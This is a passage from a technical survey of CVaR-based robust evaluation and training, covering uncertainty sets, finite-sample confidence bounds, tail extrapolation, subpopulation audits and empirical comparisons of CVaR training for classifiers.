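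A limit on variance can replace M. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) combines an average movement of up to ρ with arbitrary corruption of a share ε of the data, and assumes that the true distribution has a variance of at most 1 in every direction. With d features, the typical distance from the mean is at most √d, and a share ε of the probability can contribute at most √(dε) to the average distance. The loss from using corrupted data is therefore at most a constant times L(ρ + √(dε)). For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, √(dε) is 1. The paper designs this set for training data that contain bad records. To use it against new situations in deployment, a designer would have to assume a limit on the variance of Q, and a few very distant outcomes can push the variance above that limit.

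Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions or Quantiles?*, combine past data with a prescribed level of stress. They take a 2-Wasserstein ball around a distribution fitted to past losses and keep only the distributions whose CVaR is at least a chosen floor. They derive exact formulas for the worst case of any spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of quantiles that gives higher quantiles at least as much weight as lower ones.

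The floor removes mild distributions from the ball and adds no severe ones, so it can never raise the worst case. In the paper's example, raising the floor past a threshold lowers the worst-case risk, because in the remaining distributions more of the limited movement goes to the part of the tail that the floor concerns. If the risk measure is CVaR at the same tail fraction as the floor, the paper's formulas imply that the floor has no effect on the worst case. A designer who wants more severe scenarios in the set has to enlarge the ball or change the distribution at its centre.

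### Adding designed scenarios to P

Changing the centre is often the most practical choice. The evaluator adds scenarios that did not occur, scores them by simulation or expert judgement, and computes CVaR from the widened distribution

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εS

where S is the distribution of the added scenarios and ε is their weight. Love and Bayraksan likewise allow scenarios from simulation or from experts, including ones that the decision maker especially wants to guard against.

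Under P′, the ratio cap lets the added scenarios make up at most ε/α of deployment, so to cover a share t, the evaluator sets ε = αt. Covering fires in 1% of runs with α = 0.05 takes ε = 0.0005, and CVaR under P′ is then 163.9, the same figure the excess-mass bound gave. The evaluator chooses ε based on how large a share the guarantee should cover, so ε need not be an estimate of how often fires happen.

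Adding a scenario to the test log as if it were an ordinary run can give it far too much weight. In a log of about 100 runs, one simulated fire has a weight of 0.01, so CVaR covers sites where up to 20% of runs end in a fire, and its value is about 2,060. Explicit weights avoid this problem and let the evaluator cover several scenarios at once, whereas a total variation ball counts only the costliest. Adding staircase falls, with a cost of 1,000 and a share of up to 1%, raises the ceiling from 163.9 to about 174.

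Random disturbances widen P in a similar way. The normally distributed measurement from the previous section exceeds the density-ratio cap of 20 when it shifts up by 3. If the tests add independent normal noise that doubles the standard deviation from 1 to 2, the highest density ratio falls to about 9, well below the cap. The noise also raises the worst-case expected cost. If the cost is the measurement itself, CVaR at α = 0.05 doubles from 2.06 to 4.13, while the true mean after the shift is 3.

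This works because the noise is in the direction of the shift. But in the earlier example, where 900 independent features each shift by 0.1, adding equal independent noise to every feature leaves the highest density ratio above 10³⁸, however large the noise is. So the designer has to know roughly which combination of features will change.

Widened tests protect only against the situations that were added, in the proportions that the weights allow. If the evaluator adds fires but overlooks falls on the staircase, those falls still have probability zero under P′, and no value of α covers them. A simulated fire that costs 10,000 also doesn't protect against a real one that costs a million.

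The table compares the options for the running example, with α = 0.05, M = 10,000, a free or added share of 1%, L = 1 per metre and a distance of 0.5 metres. Each figure is an upper bound on expected cost in deployment.

| Uncertainty set | Ceiling | Figure | Needed besides P | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap alone | CVaR | 64 | α | Does not cover new outcomes |
| Total variation, share r | r·M + (1 − r) × CVaR at 1 − r | 103.7 | r, M | Infinite without M; strong reweighting needs r near 1 |
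| Contamination, share r | r·M + (1 − r) × mean | 103.7 | r, M | Infinite without M; every old outcome keeps at least 1 − r of its probability |
| Ratio cap with a share h exempt | h·M + (1 − h) × CVaR at α(1 − h) | 163.9 | α, h, M | Infinite without M |
| Average movement r, then ratio cap | CVaR + L·r/α | 74 | α, r, L, a distance | Small α magnifies r; useless at sudden jumps |
| Greatest movement r with ratio cap | CVaR of the highest cost within r | At most 64.5 | α, r, a distance, a model of nearby costs | Does not cover distant situations |
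| Greatest movement δ with a free share r | r·M + (1 − r) × CVaR at 1 − r of the highest cost within δ | At most 104.2 | r, δ, M, a distance, a model of nearby costs | Infinite without M; does not cover strong reweighting |
| Designed scenarios added to P, then ratio cap | CVaR under P′ | 163.9 | α, the scenarios, their costs and weights | Does not cover scenarios that nobody added |

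## Estimating the guarantee from a finite sample

The ceilings so far treat the probabilities under P as known. An evaluator usually has only the costs of n test runs, and computes CVaR as if each run had probability 1/n. This empirical distribution includes only the recorded runs, so the worst-case reweighting can only shift weight among them. An outcome that is possible under P but did not occur in the tests gets zero weight, as if it were impossible.

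The estimate is the average of the highest αn costs. With n = 1,000, that is ten costs at α = 0.01 and one at α = 0.001. For smaller α, the estimate stays at the highest observed cost, which it can never exceed.

Ten costs are too few to estimate CVaR reliably if the tail contains a rare, severe event. Suppose one in 10,000 of the delivery robot's runs ends in a battery fire costing 10,000, while collisions and damaged parcels keep their usual frequencies. The true CVaR at α = 0.01 is 199. About 90% of samples of 1,000 runs contain no fire, and the estimate is then 100. Most of the rest contain one fire, and the estimate is (10,000 + 9 × 100)/10 = 1,090. Over many samples the estimates average about 199, but the evaluator has only one sample, and its estimate is almost never near 199.

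If costs vary continuously, P lies outside the uncertainty set built around the sample, because the sample gives probability zero to every value it does not contain. In *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) point out the same problem for f-divergence balls, which cannot contain a continuous P unless they contain every distribution. The worst-case identity therefore does not guarantee that the estimate exceeds the expected cost, even when deployment matches P exactly, so that guarantee requires a separate statistical argument.

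### Error and confidence bounds

In the running example at α = 0.05, the tail of a 1,000-run sample contains 50 runs. One extra collision displaces a damaged parcel from the tail and raises the estimate by 90/50 = 1.8. The number of collisions varies between samples with a standard deviation of 5.4, so the standard error of the estimate is 5.4 × 1.8, or about 9.7. For large samples in general, it is approximately

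the standard deviation of (C − VaR)+, divided by α√n

At most a fraction α of outcomes cost more than VaR, so the large-sample standard error of the CVaR estimate is no more than the root-mean-square excess within the tail divided by √(αn). Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many tail points, and making α ten times smaller means ten times as many runs are needed to get the same number of tail points.

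The standard error is only an approximation, and a poor one when the tail has few points. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved a bound that holds at any sample size if costs lie between a known minimum a and maximum b. As *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) restates it, with probability at least 1 − δ,

CVaR ≤ estimate + (b − a) × √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn))

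The bound assumes that the runs are independent draws from P and that costs have a continuous distribution. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the added term is smaller than b − a only when αn is above about 20. With ten tail points, the bound is always at least b, the known maximum cost, so it adds no information.

Thomas and Learned-Miller derived another bound in 2019 that also works for discrete costs. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, by which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample understates the chance of exceeding any given cost by at most

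ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

This holds for all costs at once, provided δ is at most 0.5. In the worst case consistent with it, a share ε of the sample's probability moves from the lowest costs to b, and the bound is the CVaR of the resulting distribution. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives this interpretation, which is simpler than the original formula. The calculation resembles the one for a total variation ball, but here the moved share accounts for sampling error rather than a shift in deployment.

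If ε is at least α, the whole tail moves to b. At α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this happens with fewer than about 15,000 runs. The table gives results for the running example at α = 0.05, assuming the sample frequencies match P, which makes the estimate 64.

| Runs | Tail points | Standard error | 95% upper bound if b = 100 | 95% upper bound if b = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 9.7 | 100 | 7,763 |
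| 10,000 | 500 | 3.1 | 86 | 2,509 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 71 | 837 |

The last two columns use the same data and differ only in the assumed maximum, b. The original paper stated that the upper bound does not depend on b. Thomas (2020) corrects this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, noting that the bound does depend on b, though not on the minimum, a. Thomas also notes that neither bound is always better, since Brown's margin grows only as 1/√α as α shrinks, while the other margin grows as 1/α.

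Some results replace the assumption of a maximum cost with another assumption about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) assumes that high costs become rare at least as fast as under a normal or an exponential distribution. For heavier tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) assumes a limit on a moment of the cost, such as its mean square, and truncates extreme values before averaging.

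The test runs can also come from a simulator whose costs are distributed slightly differently from real ones. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) shows how to account for the difference when the gap between the two distribution functions has a known limit. In the simplest case, we add that limit to ε. Even a limit of 0.01, or one percentage point of probability, raises the table's bound on the worst 5% from 71 to 89.

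### When the tests contain no failures

Suppose a system passes all of 3,000 independent pass-or-fail trials, so its estimated CVaR is 0 at every α. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, which is 0.1% here, and it is lower for any larger p. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%.

For pass-or-fail costs, CVaR is p/α up to a maximum of 1, so the certified worst case at α = 0.01 is 0.001/0.01 = 10%. With 95% confidence, then, at most 10% of runs will fail in any deployment that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as in testing.

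After n trials without a failure, the certified worst case is about 3/(αn), or three divided by the number of tail points. At α = 0.01, it is about 10% after 3,000 trials and 1% after 30,000. After 300 trials there are only three tail points, and the certified worst case is about 100%. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit on p to about 0.16% and the certified worst case to about 16%, while the estimate would rise from 0 to 3.3%.

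Common ways of calculating error bars fail when every observation is zero. The sample's standard deviation is then zero, so the usual normal approximation gives an interval from 0 to 0. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the bootstrap for probabilities close to zero, repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed data. The bootstrap allows for lopsided errors, but every new sample drawn from 3,000 zeros also consists of zeros, so the interval is still from 0 to 0.

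Zhao and colleagues also observe that a failure rate of one in a million is a large risk for a language model that answers billions of queries. Certifying that average rate at 95% confidence takes three million failure-free trials, or 300 million if the rate must hold under a hundredfold reweighting.

The zero-failure calculation can also tighten a bound on graded costs. In the table above, the bound of 2,509 for 10,000 runs allows for 1.2% of runs costing 10,000, although no test run cost more than 100. With half of the 5% error allowance, we can use the zero-failure calculation to show that at most about 0.04% of runs cost more than 100. We can then use the other half for the Thomas and Learned-Miller bound, and combining the two limits lowers the ceiling to about 161. The evaluator should fix the threshold of 100 before looking at the data.

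### Extrapolating beyond the largest observed cost

Extreme value theory, the study of the highest values in large samples, offers a way to estimate parts of the tail that a sample does not reach. Deo's extrapolation from moderately rare events assumes that the tail beyond some starting level t₀ follows a regular pattern. For heavy-tailed costs, the pattern is a power law:

P(C > t) ≈ P(C > t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−γ)

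The tail index γ measures how fast high costs become rare, and a smaller γ means a heavier tail. The Hill estimator of γ is 1 divided by the average of ln(C/t₀) over the runs whose cost C exceeds t₀.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 runs cost more than 10 and the average logarithm is 1/3, so that γ is 3. At α = 0.001, the formula gives a VaR of 46. CVaR for a power law is VaR × γ/(γ − 1), which is 70 here. The direct estimate would be the cost of the worst run. But the Hill estimate has a standard error of about 10% when it uses 100 runs, and that error alone makes any CVaR from about 47 to 105 plausible.

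That range is valid only if the same power law continues beyond the data. Deo also treats a lighter class of tails, which includes the normal and exponential distributions, but some familiar distributions, such as the lognormal, belong to neither class. The method helps little if the worst costs have a different cause from the rest. Fitting a curve to the costs of dropped parcels cannot predict a battery fire, and the three possible costs in the running example do not form a smooth tail.

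A chi-squared ball around the fitted tail would allow for errors in the fit, but Deo's formulas show that the inflation noted earlier can be severe. For a power law with γ = 3, CVaR grows in proportion to α^(−1/3) as α shrinks, while the worst case over a chi-squared ball of fixed size grows roughly as α^(−2/3). When α falls by a factor of 1,000, CVaR therefore rises about tenfold and the worst case about a hundredfold. With lighter tails, the inflation approaches a constant factor, 2 for exponential costs and 1.4 for normal ones.

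To exclude heavier tails, Deo uses a divergence with a penalty that grows exponentially at high density ratios. In a simulation with γ = 3 and α = 0.01, the resulting set gave 1.1 times the true CVaR, while a chi-squared ball around the same fitted tail gave 1.9 times. A chi-squared ball around a normal distribution with the right mean and variance gave only 0.3 times the true value, a dangerous underestimate, because the ball did not make up for the wrong tail at its centre. Excluding heavier tails is safe only if the fitted tail is close to the truth, and the data can't establish this for events much rarer than any in the sample.

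### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A pass or fail result reveals little about how close a system came to failing. Tests of a language model can reveal more because the model produces its answers at random, so each query has its own probability of a bad answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the elicitation probability. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or, for a specific harmful answer, compute it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

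Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large deployment from a small test set. They assume that the negative logarithm of the elicitation probability at the top 1/n of queries follows a power law in n. For example, if the probability is 10⁻⁶ at the top 1% of queries and 10⁻⁴ at the top 0.1%, the negative logarithm (base 10) falls from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its value. Under the power law, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in n, so it is about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, where the probability is about 1.7%. In practice, they fit the power law to the ten highest values in the test set.

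They tested this on Claude models from 2024, using queries that ask how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a lognormal curve to the whole test set, was too low 72% of the time. The first method's forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some were very far off.

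In CVaR terms, the forecast quantity is VaR at α = 1/n, with a query's elicitation probability as its cost. Averaging the forecast values over the worst fraction α would give CVaR, the highest failure rate under any reweighting of queries within the cap. This estimate could be much more informative than the zero-failure limit of 3/(αn), but it relies on the fitted line, while the zero-failure limit needs only independent trials.

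Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they caution that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Applying the ratio cap to the forecast would cover a change in how often each query occurs, but not a new kind of attack. The deployments they simulated were at most about a thousand times the size of the test set, whereas real deployments can be millions of times its size.

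### Auditing a fixed system at several values of α

An evaluator who doesn't know which shift to expect can calculate CVaR at several values of α and report the smallest α at which the system still meets its cost limit. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, call this value α* and treat it as a certificate of robustness. A smaller α* is better because the system meets its limit in smaller subpopulations. CVaR never rises as α increases, so bisection finds α*.

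The table applies this to the delivery robot with a cost limit of 20. As before, 2% of runs take place at the loading dock, where the average cost is 32, compared with 3.12 elsewhere.

| α | CVaR of realised cost | CVaR of average cost by location |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 18.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 64 | 14.7 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 32 |
| Smallest α that meets the limit of 20 | 0.185 | 0.034 |

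The robot meets its limit up to a ratio cap of 5.4 if any outcome can become more common, and up to a cap of 29 if only the mix of locations can change. An audit report must therefore give both α* and the attributes that define the groups.

With many attributes, most combinations occur too rarely for their average costs to be known, so Li and colleagues estimate them with a predictive model:

1. Split the test data into several parts and set one aside. Use the others to fit a model that predicts cost from the attributes.
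2. Apply the model to the part set aside and calculate the CVaR of the predicted costs.
3. Correct this figure by adding the average difference between actual and predicted cost among the runs in the predicted tail.
4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

Without the correction in the third step, a model that underestimates the cost for the worst groups would make the system look safer than it is. The correction can also let the error shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n even if the predictive model improves more slowly. Li and colleagues' finite-sample error bounds still grow in proportion to 1/α.

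They applied the audit to models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, using data from 4,788 patients. They suggest α = 0.05 because the smallest racial group makes up that share of patients aged 50 or over. At this α, the prediction error was up to six times the average error. Linear regression did about as well as three more complex models across the range of α, so the audit gave no reason to prefer a more complex model here.

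In a second test, Li and colleagues compared the audit's predictions with later results. They audited four models that classify land use on earlier satellite images, then evaluated them on images from 2016 to 2018. All four were about 60% accurate on the earlier images. One had the lowest average loss, but another, a version of the image model CLIP, did better in the audit, and its advantage grew as α shrank. On the later images, the CLIP model had the highest accuracy, 56% compared with 51–53% for the others. On images from Africa, where all the models did worst, its loss was 3.1, compared with 4.5–5.6 for the others.

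This is encouraging evidence that the audit can rank models better than average loss does, but it comes from one comparison of four models and doesn't show whether the ceilings held. CLIP had also trained on 400 million captioned images, far more than the others had seen, and that training could have helped with new images in ways that no reweighting of the old ones measures.

Sampling error also affects α*. If the robot's test log has 1,000 runs, only 20 are at the dock, and their average cost has a standard error of about 10. A 95% upper limit on the dock's average cost is then about 48 instead of 32, which raises α* by location from 0.034 to about 0.054, even if everything else is exact. Li and colleagues estimate α* from the data without such a margin, so a guarantee requires finding the smallest α at which the upper confidence bound meets the limit. For the system with 3,000 failure-free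 trials and a limit of 10% failures, the estimated α* is 0, which suggests that any reweighting is safe, but the α* certified using the confidence bound is 0.01.

The audit also needs data that was not used to train or choose the system. Liu and colleagues explain that when a team searches over options on a sample, the lowest cost it finds is, on average, below the true lowest cost, a bias called the optimizer's curse. Suppose a team tests ten different robots, each on its own 1,000 runs, and all ten have a true CVaR of 64 and a standard error of 9.7. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 49 on average. That estimate is lowest only by chance, so a team that selects that robot needs a fresh set of runs to learn that its CVaR is still 64.

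## Training classifiers on CVaR and what it achieved

CVaR can be minimised during training as well as measured in an audit. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) adjusts a classifier's parameters to lower its average loss over the training examples. The loss is usually the log loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. CVaR training instead lowers the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. Researchers hope this will make the classifier do well on small groups that ordinary training neglects, without anyone having to label those groups.

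### One training step and its bias

Ranking every example before each step would be slow, so the usual procedure works on small random batches:

1. Draw n examples and compute the loss of each.
2. Find the worst-case weights within the batch. When αn is a whole number, the αn highest losses share the weight equally.
3. Hold these weights fixed and change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted loss fastest.

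With n = 200 and α = 0.05, each step uses the ten examples with the highest losses and ignores the other 190.

The CVaR of a small batch is too low on average. In the running example, the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 64. The worst 5% of a 20-example batch is a single example. Only 46% of such batches contain a collision, and in the others the highest cost is at most 10, so the batch CVaR averages about 50. With 200 examples it averages about 63. The error goes in this direction because the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is minimized over w separately for each batch, and the average of these minima is at most the minimum for a single shared w, which is the true CVaR.

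*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proves that the shortfall is at most a constant times B/√(αn), where B is the highest possible loss, so the simplest remedy is a larger batch. The paper also analyses a remedy that uses less computation, which adds a correction from a larger batch of random size to the gradient for each small batch. To compute the correction, the method takes the gradient for the larger batch, subtracts the average of the gradients for its two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of drawing that batch size. On average, the corrected gradient equals the gradient for a very large batch. With small batches of 10, matching the average gradient for a batch of 5,120 takes an average of 100 examples per step.

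In the experiments, which trained linear classifiers on features from existing networks, correcting for bias made the steps so variable that uncorrected batches worked better. The bias was small for most batch sizes above 10. Batches of 50 to 5,000 came within 2% of the optimum with between a ninth and a thirty-sixth of the computation needed to use all the data at every step. The bias did little harm because the classifier that minimises the batch estimate is close to the one that minimises the true CVaR. The batch estimates are still too low to serve as upper bounds.

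### Networks that fit every training example

A network with more parameters than training examples can often fit every example, which brings every training loss close to zero. The weighted average loss is then close to zero under any reweighting. CVaR on the training data is therefore close to zero at every α, and further training can barely reduce the largest losses.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the weights do not change which solution a linear model with squared loss reaches, provided the inputs are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero. Suppose a model has three parameters and two training examples, one with input (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and the other with input (0, 1, 0) and target 2. Each training step moves the parameters only along these inputs, so the third parameter keeps its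 starting value. The first two parameters approach 1 and 2, and the weights affect only how fast they do so.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks and, with log loss, to linear classifiers. Most of these extensions require every example to keep a positive weight, but CVaR gives zero weight to examples outside the tail. The linear result with squared loss doesn't require positive weights. It applies to CVaR training whenever training CVaR reaches zero, because the mean loss can't be higher than CVaR.

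A penalty on large parameter changes can make CVaR training produce a different model from ordinary training, but only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. For a wide network with squared loss, if the average training loss still falls below ε, the outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model and six images of digits, using two other reweighting methods. Both reweighting methods ended at the same parameters as ordinary training when the penalty was weak. A penalty 100 times stronger led them to different parameters, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

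This failure appears in experiments by Sagawa and others, which Zhai and colleagues cite. Robust methods at first did better on test data than ordinary training, but their performance fell to its level after enough passes through the data, unless the training included a strong penalty. Stopping early can preserve some of the advantage. The theorems assume long training and either linear models or extremely wide networks, so they don't prove that every practical network behaves this way. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result, concluding that reweighting cannot improve on ordinary training when a model has far more parameters than examples.

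### Better loss without better accuracy

With a pass-or-fail cost, CVaR ranks classifiers by their error rate until CVaR reaches 1. Training cannot use this cost because it changes in jumps, so log loss is used instead. Log loss takes many values, but that may not stop CVaR from favoring the classifiers with the lowest error rate.

For a fixed w, however, minimising CVaR is the same as ordinary training with the loss (ℓ − w)+, where ℓ is the original loss. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* proves similarly that, for f-divergence sets, any solution of the robust training problem also solves an ordinary one with a steeper loss. With two classes, enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the steeper loss still leads to the classifier with the fewest errors under P, as long as examples on the decision boundary keep some weight. These examples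 have a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so they keep their weight under CVaR if VaR is below 0.69, which is roughly when the classifier's error rate is below α. Under these conditions, CVaR training and ordinary training lead to the same decisions.

With limited data or a simple model, robust and ordinary training can lead to different decisions, but the benefit may still appear mainly in the loss rather than in accuracy. Levy and colleagues mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones. Compared with ordinary training, robust training with CVaR or chi-squared sets lowered the log loss of the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% but raised that subgroup's accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, robust training raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by about four percentage points and lowered average accuracy by about one.

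*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* also compares the methods on eight datasets, using a KL ball instead of a ratio cap. Robust training had a higher average test error than ordinary training on all eight, so by the paper's theorem its worst-case error rate over the ball could not be lower either. The paper suggests reweighting whole groups named by the designer, such as classes, instead of individual examples. On an income-prediction dataset, this raised the average error from 15.3% to 18.7% but lowered the worst-case error over shifts in the class mix from 30.4% to 19.1%. This worst-case error fell on seven of the eight datasets.

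### Mislabelled examples in the tail

An example with the wrong label tends to have a high loss, so CVaR training gives it extra weight. Zhai and colleagues demonstrate the effect in *DORO* with 5,049 records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether someone will reoffend. CVaR training had lower accuracy than ordinary training, and its accuracy rose and fell sharply from one pass over the data to the next, even though the CVaR of the loss fell steadily.

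They then removed about a fifth of the records, the ones that ordinary training fitted worst, and CVaR training became accurate and stable. This alone does not prove that bad labels caused the earlier failures, because the removal also discards difficult but correct records, which CVaR is supposed to protect. Their next test is more convincing: they reversed 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which barely affected ordinary training but made CVaR training inaccurate and unstable again.

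Their remedy is to drop the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and compute CVaR on the rest. With a batch of 1,000, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, each training step drops the ten highest losses and uses the next 99. They tested this on COMPAS, on detecting blond hair in photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and on detecting toxic online comments (CivilComments). The table gives percentage accuracy in the worst demographic or label group.

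| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR after dropping the highest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

The remedy improved on plain CVaR in all three cases, but it was clearly better than ordinary training only on CelebA. The gain on COMPAS was tiny, and the confidence intervals on CivilComments overlapped. The remedy also reduced the instability without removing it. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy during training was 21 percentage points for CVaR, 17 for the remedy and 9 for ordinary training.

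High loss alone does not show whether an example is mislabeled or belongs to a rare group. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the training images, so dropping the 1% with the highest loss could remove all of it. Zhai and colleagues prove a bound on the worst group's loss, but it contains the term (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)), where σ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss. For α = 0.008, ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, this term is about 38, which makes the bound too high to be useful.

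The best value of α in the CelebA tests was also about 0.25, which caps the ratio at 4. A shift to the smallest group alone requires a cap of 125, or α = 0.008. The setting that worked best in the tests therefore gives no guarantee for that group.

### Groups that were present in training

The main comparisons of CVaR training with other methods date from 2021 to 2023 and use models that are small by current standards. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) covers four datasets in which a misleading feature usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 1.2% of the training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that relies on the background does well on average but often misclassifies waterbirds on land.

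Just Train Twice trains a classifier briefly in the ordinary way, then trains a second classifier with extra copies of the training examples the first one got wrong. The paper that introduced the method compared it with CVaR training and with group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss among groups and needs a group label for every training example. The table gives the percentage test accuracy in the worst group. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

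| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 64.4 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 60.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. By the same calculation, CVaR closed 21%. Its one large gain was on CelebA, where average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%. With group DRO, it fell only to 92.9%.

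Both Just Train Twice and CVaR emphasise high-loss examples, but Just Train Twice selects them once, while CVaR reselects them at every step. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of CVaR's tail varied between 1% and 10% during training, compared with 19% of the fixed list in Just Train Twice. When Liu and colleagues recomputed that list every 10 or 20 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy fell to 77% and 72% respectively. With updates every 30 or 50 passes, it stayed at 87% or above. This suggests that the changing tail is part of CVaR's problem, though they tested this on only one dataset.

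CVaR training doesn't need group labels in the training data, but all the figures in the table depend on group labels in the validation set, which Liu and colleagues used to choose settings such as α and the length of training. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, CVaR's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.9% to 62.0% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 36.1% on CelebA. Both lower figures are below those for ordinary training in the table, so CVaR's gains here depended on the group labels.

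Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets without using any group labels. They tried 16 random settings for each method and repeated the best setting three times. They chose it by accuracy on the worst class, which needs only the ordinary labels. Averaged over the nine datasets where every test group also appears in training, worst-group accuracy was 62.7% for CVaR and 64.4% for ordinary training.

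CVaR's results varied widely between datasets. It did better than ordinary training by 6.4 percentage points on Waterbirds and 8.5 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, but worse by 18.2 points on MultiNLI and 14.8 on a set of hospital notes. On CelebA its advantage was only 2.6 points, compared with 17.2 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Just Train Twice also lost most of its advantage, and on CelebA it did worse than ordinary training. The most successful methods kept the features that ordinary training had learned and retrained only the final layer, giving each class equal importance. The best of them averaged 66.2% over all 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training and 57.8% for CVaR.

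Results from hospitals suggest that knowing the groups is not always enough either. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used three databases of patient records, the largest with 212,140 patients, for five prediction tasks such as death in hospital. They grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity, and compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling and several versions of group DRO. With few exceptions, ordinary training did best overall, in the worst group and within each group. They did not test CVaR training.

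It was hard to decide which group the model served worst, because two measures of performance disagreed. In the largest database, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.7% of those aged 18 to 30. Log loss tends to be higher where the outcome is more common, so it was highest in groups with many deaths. But Pfohl and colleagues found that the model ranked patients by risk equally badly in these two age groups. Training that gives more weight to groups with higher loss therefore concentrates on the older patients, even if no model could predict their outcomes much better. The researchers recommend collecting more data from the groups of concern, or recording more informative features.

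A possible explanation for these findings is that reweighting helps mainly when a better classifier for the neglected group exists and ordinary training misses it. In Waterbirds, a classifier can learn to use the bird rather than the background, and extra weight on images of waterbirds on land encourages this. In the hospital data, much of the loss may come from outcomes that no classifier could predict from the records, and extra weight does not reduce that loss.

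### New domains

The other three datasets in *Change is Hard* include test groups that never appear in training. CVaR's guarantee doesn't cover these groups, though the classifier might still generalise to them.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 74.8 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Living17 | 27.7 | 27.3 |

Worst-group accuracy under CVaR training was lower on all three datasets, although the difference on Living17 is smaller than the variation between runs. Balancing the classes, in either the features or the final layer, did not help on these datasets either. Yang and colleagues found that, across their benchmark, first training the network on larger and more varied image collections raised worst-group accuracy. This agrees with the theory for networks that fit every example, in which the final model depends on the training examples and the starting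 point but not on how the examples are weighted. Improving the model through either the examples or the starting point brings in information that the original training set lacks.

### From a bound on a model to the model that training finds

The worst-case theorem bounds the expected cost of any fixed classifier, however it was trained. It does not imply that training will find a classifier with a low CVaR under P, or that lowering the CVaR of one cost will lower the CVaR of another. A network that fits every training example can still have a high CVaR on new examples.

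In the CelebA results of Liu and colleagues, ordinary training has the better bound, but CVaR training has the lower test error in the worst group. Here P is the set of test images, and each error has a cost of 1. The overall error rate is 4.4% after ordinary training and 17.5% after CVaR training. At α = 0.2, the theorem therefore gives ceilings of 22% and 87.5% on the error rate under reweighting. In the worst group, the error rate is 52.8% after ordinary training and 35.6% after CVaR training.

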